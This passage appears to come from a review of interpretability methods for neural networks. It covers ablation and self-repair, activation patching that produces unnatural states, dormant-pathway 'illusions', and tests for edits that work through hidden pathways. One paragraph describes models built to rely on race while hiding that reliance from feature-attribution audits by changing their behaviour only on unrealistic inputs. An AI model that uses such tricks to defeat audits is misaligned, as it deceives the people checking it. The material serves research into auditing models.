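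The selectivity scores account for only one property besides the one being edited. An edit that preserves the grammatical number of "keys" might still damage something nobody measured, so even AlterRep's 0.72 is an optimistic estimate of selectivity in general.

### When other components make up for the loss

Deleting a component can also have a small effect because the rest of the network responds to the deletion. A transformer's layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and MLPs, which process each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total, from which the model computes its scores for the next token, so researchers can calculate a component's direct effect, the part of the top-scoring token's score that comes straight from its output.

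Ablating a component should do at least that much damage, since it also deprives later components of input. *The Hydra Effect* found that ablation did less damage in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model, tested on 1,209 factual prompts. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which ordinarily lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

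The paper uses two toy networks to explain why this makes a null result ambiguous. In both, y = x + f, where x is a copy of the input u.

- *Self-repair*: f is 0 as long as x = u, and f becomes u if an edit sets x to 0. The output is u in both cases.
- *Erasure*: f is always −x. The output is always 0.

Setting x to 0 doesn't change the output of either network. On ordinary runs, x supplies the entire output of the first network, but it never affects the output of the second. The network with two interchangeable pathways, A and B, gives the same null result in a third way, without any other component changing in response to the edit.

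*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) later found the effect more widely, across model sizes and families. When it ablated individual attention heads on a million tokens of ordinary text, other heads partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL left the right answer's lead 0.97 points higher than the loss of their contributions implied. Increased contributions from remaining components accounted for 0.51 of this. Storing the model's weights at deliberately low precision, which damages heads without removing them, also produced compensation.

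It would be odd for a network to hold components in reserve for damage that never occurs in use. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it doesn't. They studied four language models judging whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers moved them in steps from their normal value (λ = 1) to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1). They then measured how much each of 81 later neurons and directions contributed to the verdict, and found that in 68 cases the contribution followed a straight line:

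E(λ) = own + γλ

A component that switches on only in an emergency would stay flat and then jump. A straight line with negative γ means that the component always works against the core neurons, but does so less as their signal weakens. Of the 68, 52 were counterweights of this kind. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the results at intermediate values fairly well. The researchers had selected neurons that promote or suppress words such as "true", so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) supports the general picture by showing that, in unedited runs, later layers correct earlier ones several times on nearly every token.

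Ablating components one at a time can miss those that compensate when others are removed. Earlier research identified eight attention heads in GPT-2 small as backups in a task about picking the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone, which barely distinguished these eight from the others (AUROC 0.60). Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised the AUROC to 0.94.

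Ablating one head at a time can also mislead when many heads each contribute a little, even if no other head compensates. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined how models answer questions about pictures that conflict with what they learned in training. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-VL, ablating 21 heads together changed many answers, and in 85.5% of those cases ablating any single head left the answer unchanged. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60% of the group's effect. Ablating a single head shifted the scores in both models, but usually by too little to change the answer.

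### What to compare an ablation with

Counting only changed answers would have missed those shifts. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined this problem and two others in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads.

Huang measured the log-probability of the right answer because an ablation can lower it even when accuracy doesn't fall. The model got 0% of a set of arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on them. It got 99.5% right on a task that required copying a word from earlier in the prompt, and an ablation could make the right answers much less probable without lowering its accuracy.

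Existing code for removing one attention head from GPT-2 instead removed part of the combined output of all twelve heads in a layer. GPT-2 mixes the heads' outputs before adding them to the running total, and the code set some of the numbers to zero after the mixing. Its results for the 144 heads had almost no correlation with those of a correct ablation (0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

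With the correct method, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying examples and tested them on another 100. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of five heads matched the effect of the chosen five. Testing on new examples matters because heads can rank highly partly by luck, and comparing within layers matters because removing any head does more damage in some layers than in others.

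A fair comparison group isn't always available. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B. Ablating the whole group destroyed 97.1% of the effect under study. Ablating a control group with the same number of heads in each layer destroyed 90.5%, but 222 of those heads were also in the original group, because some layers didn't have enough others. The similar result therefore doesn't show that there is nothing special about the original group. A control group of the same size drawn only from the remaining heads destroyed 2.9%, but it couldn't have the same number of heads in each layer.

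### Readable reasoning that the answer doesn't need

Comparison models matter just as much when the evidence is a readable pattern. Latent reasoning models work through a problem in a series of hidden states, often called latent thoughts, instead of writing out their steps in words. Earlier studies found structure in these states. In one model, Coconut, the states seemed to hold several possible routes through a graph and gradually narrow to the right one. In another, CODI, they seemed to contain the intermediate results of a calculation.

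In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) reproduced both patterns in GPT-2 small versions of the models, but also found them in models that lack the proposed mechanism. One of these is trained like Coconut but uses fixed filler tokens instead of latent thoughts, so no hidden state feeds into the next. It showed Coconut's search pattern about as clearly as Coconut did, and its hidden states matched correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did.

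The researchers then removed the latent thoughts, or the filler tokens, and measured accuracy again.

| Model | Graph task: intact | Graph task: removed | Arithmetic: intact | Arithmetic: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Filler tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut with its training stages mixed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

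On the graph task, Coconut's thoughts contain a search pattern, but the model does just as well without those thoughts. On arithmetic, removing the thoughts makes Coconut and CODI much worse but improves the version with mixed training.

The thoughts can still affect answers on the graph task, despite the null result. Coconut changed its answers significantly more often when the researchers greatly amplified the directions to which the answer was most sensitive than when they amplified random ones. Aswal and colleagues suggest that the models may solve the task by another route once the thoughts are gone, but a different test makes it unlikely that the thoughts play a large role. The researchers ran the model on a problem with a different answer and inserted the thoughts from the original problem. This restored none of the original behaviour on the graph task, although on arithmetic, for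 both Coconut and CODI, it restored more than inserting the prompt's activations did.

### What a null result and a positive result establish

When an ablation changes nothing, the analyst can conclude that the output on the tested inputs doesn't depend on what the edit removed, as long as the rest of the network is free to respond. To conclude that the network doesn't use a piece of information, they must also know that the edit removed it everywhere it might be used, that nothing compensated for the loss, and that the measure could have detected a change.

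In one of Jiang's runs, deleting 23 directions from the last layer of a Mamba network trained on parity brought a new probe down to 51.4%, where guessing gives 50%, but the network lost no accuracy. The network computes its answer only from that layer, so parity must still have been there in a form that the linear probe could not find. The run shows only that the network can do without the linear form of the information, not that it doesn't need parity at that point.

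A positive result needs fewer assumptions. If ablating a component does much more damage than ablating comparable ones, on examples that weren't used to choose it, then the output depends on that component under the conditions of the test. This reveals little about what the component does. Huang's five heads passed that test on the copying task. To see whether their role was specific to copying, Huang compared the effect of removing them on copying with the effect on arithmetic. The difference was larger than for random heads, but chance would produce one that large about 8% of the time, and in a bigger repeat that rose to 27%. Removing these heads may disrupt GPT-2 small in general. In the smaller DistilGPT2, the same comparison did support a role specific to copying.

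Part of the damage may also come from setting a head's output to exactly zero, which creates an activation that never occurred in training. Huang did not repeat the experiment with average values or with activations from other inputs.

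## How an edit can mislead by creating states the network never enters

Setting a head's output to zero can create an activation unfamiliar to the network. A more careful method is to copy the activation from a run on another input. As Geiger and colleagues point out, such swaps use only values that real inputs produce, whereas other edits can set a variable to any value. But the edited state still combines values from two runs, and there may be no ordinary input that produces that combination.

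### Swapping one coordinate

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and three co-authors (2025) show how this happens. Suppose a layer has two units, and the activations of all ordinary inputs in some class fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, the source activation is (r, 0) and the base activation is (0, r), both on the edge of the disc. Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (r, r), and its distance from the centre is

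√(r² + r²) = r√2

which is about 41% further out than the edge. More generally, copying the first coordinate of (u₁, u₂) into (v₁, v₂) leaves the disc whenever u₁² + v₂² is larger than r². If we pick both points at random from the disc, this happens about 9% of the time.

Grant and colleagues also prove which shapes avoid the problem. They call a set of activations patch-closed if swapping any coordinates between any two members gives another member. This holds only if the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. We can build any such combination by starting from a member with the right first coordinate and copying in each remaining coordinate from a member that has the right value. Each swap gives another member, so the finished combination must be in the set. If the set also contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a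 box with sides parallel to the axes, which rules out balls, ellipsoids and tilted boxes.

Swaps can also create states that never occur naturally in the three-unit network that detects whether exactly one input is on. Across the four possible input settings, h₁ takes three values, and h₂ and h₃ take two each. That allows 12 combinations, but the network produces only four of them, and repeated swaps can reach the other eight.

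Rotating the axes before swapping sometimes avoids creating states the network never enters. In the toy network whose hidden units are its two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, swapping a single unit can give a state that none of the four inputs produces. After rotating back, the four states are the corners of a square that lines up with the axes, so every swap gives one of those four states. If a network's states form a disc, no rotation helps, because a disc has the same shape in every orientation.

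The theorem guarantees only that at least one swap leaves the set. It doesn't establish how many do, or whether leaving the set makes a swap's result less informative.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call an edited activation *divergent* if it lies outside the natural support of the class that the edit is meant to produce. Whether the divergence matters depends on how later layers process the activation.

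Divergence is *harmless* if it does not affect the later computation. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W, and the edit has added an unnatural part v for which Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, so v has no effect on anything that follows. In the three-unit network, setting h₃ to 1 on the input (0, 0) gives the state (0, 0, 1), which never occurs, but the output stays the same because h₃ has an output weight of 0. Similarly, if a layer uses only the sign of an activation, changing that activation from 5 to 2 has no effect, even if 2 never occurs alongside the other activations in that run.

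A divergence can be harmless for one claim and harmful for another. Suppose the next unit computes h₁ − h₂, and an edit adds 1 to both h₁ and h₂. The edit doesn't change the unit's value, so claims about that value are safe. But it does change the contributions of h₁ and h₂, so a claim about what h₁ contributes by itself is not safe.

Divergence is *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output after the edit. It can also be pernicious if it changes the network's behaviour only in contexts the researcher didn't test. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) defines the term for the most common claim, that the network's own mechanism uses the edited activation. An edit is pernicious for that claim if its result depends on later computation that doesn't occur in ordinary runs with the same output.

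### A decision that flips through a silent unit

Grant and colleagues illustrate a hidden pathway with a small network. Four activations, h₁ to h₄, feed into three units:

- u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and a positive score means class A. Class A has two ordinary activations, A1 and A2, and class B has two, B1 and B2.

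A common way to turn one class into another is to add the difference between their averages. The average for class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average for class B is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the edit that turns B into A adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
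| B2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B1 after the edit | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 after the edit | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The edit flips both B1 and B2 to class A. For B1, the whole score comes from u₃, which is 0 on all four ordinary activations, so the edit did not trigger the network's usual way of recognising class A.

For B2, the score comes from u₁, which the network also uses to recognise A1. All three units have exactly the values they have for A1, so later layers receive the same input as in an ordinary A1 run. The edited activation is still divergent, because h₄ is always 0 in class A. u₁ also now receives contributions from h₁, h₂ and h₄, whereas for A1 it receives a contribution only from h₁. The divergence is therefore harmless for claims about anything after these three units, but not for claims about which activations u₁ normally responds to.

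To confirm that divergence caused the flips, Grant and colleagues move the edited activation to the nearest weighted average of ordinary class A activations. This puts both B1 and B2 at (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the score is 0, so neither flips. The check confirms less than it seems to, because the new point is the exact average of A1 and A2, which no ordinary input produces either. The network just doesn't classify that average as A. The result is also the same for B1 and B2, although only B1 flips through a silent unit.

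An extended version of the network shows how an edit can change behaviour only in some contexts. It picks the class with the highest of three scores, and class A wins ties:

- A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃
- B: 0.25
- C: u₃ + k − 1

Here k is a number that depends on the context. After the edit to B1, the scores are 0.25, 0.25 and k − 0.5. If k is 0, the network picks A, as the researcher intended. If k is 1, it picks C. No ordinary activation leads to C unless k is above 1.25, because u₃ is then 0. So for k between 0.75 and 1.25, the edit produces an answer that no ordinary activation would. A researcher who tested the edit only with k at 0 would call it a success, and nobody can test a language model in every context.

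### A direction that passes a patching test without being in use

Adding an average difference might activate a hidden pathway by accident. A method that searches for effective edits is more likely to find one, because it looks for any direction that produces the right output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a search can combine two directions that do nothing when swapped separately. The value of the *disconnected* direction differs between inputs, but no later part of the network uses it, so swapping it doesn't change the output. The *dormant* direction could change the output, but its value is the same on every ordinary input, so swapping it between runs has no effect either.

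Their example is a network with one input x, hidden activations (x, 0, x), and output

y = 0·h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃

The output is always x, and it comes from h₃. The disconnected direction is h₁, and the dormant one is h₂.

To patch along a direction v of length 1, we replace the activation's component along v with the source's and leave everything at right angles to v alone:

h_new = h_b + (v · h_s − v · h_b)v

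The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 is an equal mixture of h₁ and h₂. For a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden states are h_b = (1, 0, 1) and h_s = (5, 0, 5). Their components along v differ by 4/√2, so patching along v adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) to h_b. The patched state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the source's. Patching h₃ alone also gives 5, so a test based only on the output can't distinguish the two directions, even though patching along v raises h₂ to 2 and h₂ is 0 on every input.

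The patch has the largest effect when v mixes the disconnected and dormant directions equally. If v is at an angle α to the disconnected direction, the patch moves the activation along the dormant direction by an amount proportional to cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search for large effects will therefore tend towards an equal mixture.

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small, using sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, then mention John again and stop just before saying whom he gave something to. The model completes them with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier research had found that some attention heads detect whether the repeated name came first or second and pass this information to later heads. The MLP in layer 8, between these two sets of heads, seemed to contribute very little. It has 3,072 units but adds only 768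 numbers to the model's running total, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected.

The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a single direction in this MLP that stands for the order of the names, and another in the running total after layer 8. They swapped activations between sentences that differ only in the order of the names. The table shows how much of the right name's lead over the other name each swap removed. When a swap removes more than 100% of the lead, the other name usually comes out ahead.

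| What the swap replaced | MLP in layer 8 | Running total after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the running total, the direction works almost as well without its disconnected part. No direction there is completely disconnected, so the researchers treated whatever the three main later heads don't read as the disconnected part. In the MLP, removing the disconnected part destroys most of the effect, and swapping the whole activation slightly increases the right name's lead. The connected and disconnected parts had similar lengths, 0.75 and 0.65, close to the equal mixture that the theory predicts.

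The best evidence comes from repeating the search on an MLP with random weights. The researchers took the change that the swap caused there and added it to the real layer's output. This reduced the right name's lead even more than the direction in the trained MLP did, so the swap's success seems to depend on the layer's position in the network, not on what the layer learned.

### Is this an illusion or a distributed representation?

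Makelov, Lange and Nanda call such a direction an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They consider such directions a normal result of how networks spread information over many units. Several of these researchers developed distributed alignment search.

They point out that the toy network can be described in another way. Its output is also

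y = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃

which on ordinary inputs is x − x + x. The suspect direction corresponds to the first term. Patching along it changes the output to 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. On this description, the network has three copies of x, two of which cancel, and the patch correctly replaced one of them. Linear algebra gives no reason to prefer the original description.

Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network but argue that in GPT-2 a similar redescription would have to mix the MLP's units with the running total, even though different components seem to do different jobs. They also doubt that MLPs often contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly. The result with random weights supports their view, because an untrained layer can't have learned to represent the order of the names.

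An edit can also mislead when signals cancel, even if no unit is dormant. In an example from Grant and colleagues, y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and h₁ always equals h₂ on ordinary inputs. The base is (1, 1, 1, 1), where y is 1, and the source is (3, 3, −1, −1), where y is −1. Replacing only the base's h₂ with the source's changes the output to −1. This makes h₂ appear to determine the sign of the output, but on ordinary inputs h₁ cancels it completely. Grant and colleagues, too, expect this to be rare in practice.

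Wu and colleagues also criticise the practice of removing a direction's disconnected part to check whether the direction is illusory. In the toy network, everyone agrees that h₃ is a good direction, but its connected part is only (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would wrongly reject h₃.

This objection depends on the direction's length. Makelov, Lange and Nanda rescale the connected part to length 1 and patch along it. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss, and the output is exactly 5. The check still doesn't help here, because the suspect direction's connected part lies on the same line and so also gives 5. In GPT-2, where the connected part can lie anywhere in 768 dimensions, the check does separate the direction in the MLP from the one in the running total.

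The two groups also disagree about whether the MLP result was a success. After the swap, the model chose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the running total. Wu and colleagues interpret 4% as a failure to find any structure. They add that a score based on the lead can look impressive even when the model's choice doesn't change. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the rest, the lead halves but the model still chooses the right name. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one component may matter without changing the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues' own experiments support this. Their search scored 0% on each individual attention head in layer 8, including two that earlier research had identified as carriers of the signal.

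Wu and colleagues have a stronger case on factual recall. Makelov, Lange and Nanda also found directions in GPT-2 XL that replace one fact with another, for example making the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They derived each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a test supports only the algorithm "return the source's answer", and a great many directions could pass it. Passing the test therefore doesn't show where the model stores the fact, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda concluded the same.

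Wu and colleagues hold that even a perfect patching score supports claims only about the interventions that the researchers performed. The suspect direction in the toy network meets that standard, since patching along it lets researchers predict and control the output. But this doesn't show that the output depends on that direction when nobody patches it.

### The whole function and normal operation

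Both sides can be right because they are making claims about different things. One is the *whole function* F from a layer's activations to the output, including its values on states that never occur. The other is *normal operation*, which covers only the states that ordinary inputs produce and the parts of the network that carry information to the output in those states. The response to any edit is a fact about F, however strange the edited state is, but it may not be informative about normal operation.

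The whole function is worth knowing about because an attacker's prompt might put a language model into a state that ordinary prompts never produce. An edit could show in advance what the model would do in that state. But this is useful only if some input can produce the state. In the toy network, h₂ is 0 for every input, so the network's response to other values of h₂ doesn't matter to anyone who can only choose x.

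It could matter to someone who changes the network. Further training might connect x to h₂, and the output weight of 2 would then have an effect. An engineer who plans to use the average-difference edit in a product also needs to know what the edit does, including through u₃ and for every value of k.

Makelov and colleagues make a similar point about ROME, a method that changes a fact in a language model by editing the weights of one MLP layer. Using a dormant pathway is fine if the goal is only to make the model answer "Rome", but a successful edit doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact. They show that a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on a single direction, which could explain why ROME also works in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

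Researchers who score the importance of input features have long had a version of this debate. To measure what a feature contributes, they have to decide how to compute the output without it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that dropping a feature is an intervention, so its replacement values shouldn't depend on the remaining features. Choosing values this way breaks natural correlations and can create impossible examples.

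Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the question. They trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, ranked the features for each applicant, and set the top-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with interventional rankings than with rankings that respect correlations, because the latter give credit to features the model doesn't use if they correlate with features it does use. In another experiment, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and rankings that respect correlations found more of the 40 than interventional rankings did. The question there was about the biology, so it didn't matter which of the correlated genes a particular model used.

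Impossible examples can mislead when the question is how a model normally operates. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites risk-management research warning that they can give strongly correlated features implausibly large importance scores. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes how Slack and co-authors exploited the problem in 2020. They took models that relied only on a sensitive feature, such as race, for realistic applicants and changed the models' behaviour only on unrealistic ones. The sensitive feature then received an importance score of zero. The scores reflected the models' actual behaviour on unrealistic examples, but hid how the models treated every real applicant.

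The edits that can support a claim therefore depend on what the claim is about.

| Claim | Edits that can support it |
|---|---|
| The network gives this output when someone sets these activations | Any edit |
| The network would respond this way to an unusual input | Edits that create a state some input can produce |
| The network would behave this way after a certain modification | The modification itself, or an edit with the same effect, in varied contexts |
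| On ordinary inputs, this part carries information to the output | Edits that affect the output only through pathways already active on ordinary inputs |
| On ordinary inputs, the network's performance depends this much on the information | Edits that remove the information without supplying false information |

The last row matters even when there is no hidden pathway. In an example from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), a classifier uses a single component to tell apart its two possible inputs. If an edit removes the component's information, the sensible output is a probability of 0.5 for each label, and the usual penalty is log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead patches in the component's activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the penalty is infinite. The later layers are in an ordinary state in that run, but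 the penalty measures the harm from false information rather than the value of the true information.

Claims about which part carries information are the hardest to support. Edits that keep a complete layer in states it reaches naturally only repeat what recordings could show, so we can't simply limit ourselves to such edits. In the network where h₁ and h₂ both copy x and the output is h₁, setting h₁ to 0 while h₂ stays at 1 creates a state that never occurs. The edit is still good evidence that the network uses h₁, because it changes the output through the same connection that carries x on every ordinary run. Patching the mixture of h₁ and h₂ in Makelov, Lange and Nanda's network is poor evidence that the network uses that mixture, because the patch works through a unit that is otherwise always 0.

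Even this comparison depends on what we count as a part. If we describe their network as x − x + x, then after the patch each of the three terms still has a value it could take on an ordinary input, and only the combination is new. We can call the pathway hidden only if we treat the original units as the network's real parts. That is easier to justify in GPT-2, where the MLP is a separate component and the same result appears when the MLP's weights are random.

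## How often misleading edits occur and whether they can be detected or avoided

Toy networks show that an edit can work through an otherwise inactive pathway, but they don't show how often this happens in real language models. Researchers can directly measure how far their edits move activations away from natural ones.

### How far common methods move activations

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and three co-authors tested three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They added the average difference between two conditions, replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapped dimensions found by distributed alignment search. They then compared the edited activations with the natural ones that each edit was supposed to imitate. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest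 average distance that the points of one cloud must move to match another. For all three methods, this distance was larger than when they compared natural activations with each other. They add that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures how far sparse autoencoder reconstructions are from real activations, using the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of two clouds of points. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, two samples of real activations were 0.22 apart, while reconstructed activations were 1.99 from real ones. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the distance was 2.60 between real samples and 6.91 between reconstructed and real activations.

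Some edits stay much closer to natural activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering, patching and adding noise in Gemma 3 changed the length of activations by at most 10%, about as much as natural activations at the same position differ from each other. The edited activations also pointed in nearly the same direction as the originals, but so do most pairs of natural activations in that model, so this is weak evidence that the edits stayed close. The edits moved activations about equally far at every position tested, but affected the model's stated confidence at only one. This is better evidence because general disruption would not explain it, although a hidden pathway starting from that position could.

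### Planting pathways so that the right answer is known

Researchers can't easily check whether an edit worked through a model's own mechanism, because in a real model they have no known answer to compare against. In September 2026, Liu and Chen avoided this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

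In one task, the models chose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, they chose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". An edit succeeded if it made the model give another prompt's answer, such as "she" after the phrase about the king.

Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u · x − b)

where x is the input to a later layer and u is a chosen direction. The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u · x on any test prompt, so the unit is always 0 unless an edit pushes x beyond its usual range. Liu and Chen added 24 such units at a time and used their output in four ways:

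- *Silent*: new units change the scores of possible next words directly.
- *Hijacked*: the units push an existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- *Distributed*: they spread the push over 64 existing neurons.
- *In-range*: they spread it over 128 neurons, each capped so that it stays within its natural range. Only the combination of values is unnatural.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, some of which had no planted pathways. In models with planted pathways, they checked the result of each edit with the pathways on and again with them off. They counted an edit as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer only with the pathways on.

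### Why distance doesn't identify the wrong mechanism

One check for misleading edits is to measure how far the edited activation is from the nearest natural one. Liu and Chen scored this and other checks by AUROC, which measures how well a check ranks wrong-mechanism successes above genuine ones, with 0.5 being chance. On the pronoun task, the nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, depending on the model and the type of pathway, so the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were.

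According to Liu and Chen, this is probably because many planted pathways push towards the intended answer, so a small, ordinary-looking change is enough to produce it. Getting the same answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger change. Reversing the ranking wouldn't make distance a reliable check, because its AUROC on the verb task was between 0.47 and 0.62 in the two Pythia models.

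Some software uses distance to judge edits. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a library for studying reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The library measures Mahalanobis distance, which counts a shift as larger if natural activations vary little in that direction. It labels a distant edit harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. But every successful edit has a noticeable effect, including the genuine ones. In the network where h₁ and h₂ both copy x and the output is h₁, setting h₁ to 0 would count as pernicious under this rule, although the edit works through the connection the network always uses. In Liu and Chen's tests, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance alone ranged from 0.28 to 0.82.

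Grant and colleagues proposed a more careful test, which isolates the part of an edit that differs from nearby natural activations, adds that part to other natural activations, and checks whether the output changes. The test did well in a small artificial network, with an AUROC of 0.87 among successful edits, but in the language models the AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

### Clamping later neurons to their usual range

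Liu and Chen's own test, called hidden-pathway contribution, examines what happens after the edit:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts. For each later MLP neuron and each answer, record the range of values the neuron takes when the model gives that answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Make the edit and note which answer the model gives.
3. Repeat the edit, but hold every later neuron within its range for that answer, one layer at a time.
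4. Measure how much of the answer's lead disappears, and divide this by the typical lead on ordinary prompts.

In Grant and colleagues' four-activation network, for example, the class A score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃. On ordinary class A activations, u₁ is at most 0.25, u₂ is at most 0.5 and u₃ is always 0. After the edit to B1, the three values are 0, 0 and 0.5. Clamping returns u₃ to 0, which reduces the score from 0.5 to 0. After the edit to B2, the values are 0.25, 0 and 0, so clamping changes nothing.

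Suppose an edit produced 0.25, 0.5 and 0. Each value is within its range, so clamping wouldn't change the score of 0.75, but no ordinary class A activation has both u₁ and u₂ above 0. To catch such cases, Liu and Chen also tried a version that first projects the later activations onto a flat surface fitted to similar natural activations. Here that surface is the line through the values for A1 and A2, and the nearest point on it is (0.05, 0.4, 0). The score falls to 0.45, which shows that the combination is unnatural.

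The table gives the AUROCs on the pronoun task. "Visible" pathways are the silent, hijacked and distributed ones, which can push individual neurons out of range.

| Model | Nearest-neighbour distance, all pathways | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in-range | Projection and clamping, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
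| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The good results on visible pathways follow partly from how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success. Clamping a silent unit to its natural range switches it off, which almost matches that definition. They call these cases a sanity check and consider the in-range pathways the informative test. Projection helped with in-range pathways in the Pythia models and on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B (AUROC 0.85). But on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, no check they tried was reliably better than chance.

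### Searches tend to find the shortcut

Liu and Chen also ran distributed alignment search on models with planted pathways to test whether it would find the model's own mechanism or the shortcut. On the pronoun task, visible pathways supplied more than half of the answer's lead in 81% to 100% of the successes, depending on the model and pathway. On the verb task, that share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but between 47% and 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

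In GPT-2, the search on the pronoun task succeeded on about 90% of examples. A researcher who saw only this interchange-intervention accuracy would have had no reason to suspect the planted pathways. But Liu and Chen had made these pathways easy to exploit. Pushing an activation one standard deviation past a unit's threshold changed the lead by about 3 points, and they had kept every prompt whose ordinary lead was above 1. The results show what a search does when a strong shortcut exists, but they don't measure how common such shortcuts are.

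A penalty can steer the search away from misleading edits. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalised directions that put later layers into unnatural states. On the pronoun task with visible planted pathways, the share of successes that relied mainly on those pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't work when they prevented the search from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. The search still succeeded on 17% to 41% of examples, and at least 92% of those successes relied mainly on planted pathways.

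### What the test found in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the four models without planted pathways, adding the task of picking the right name in three of them. They flagged an edit if clamping removed more than a typical natural lead. For every standard method they tried, including patching, average differences and distributed alignment search, they flagged at most 0.8% of successful edits in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen2.5-7B.

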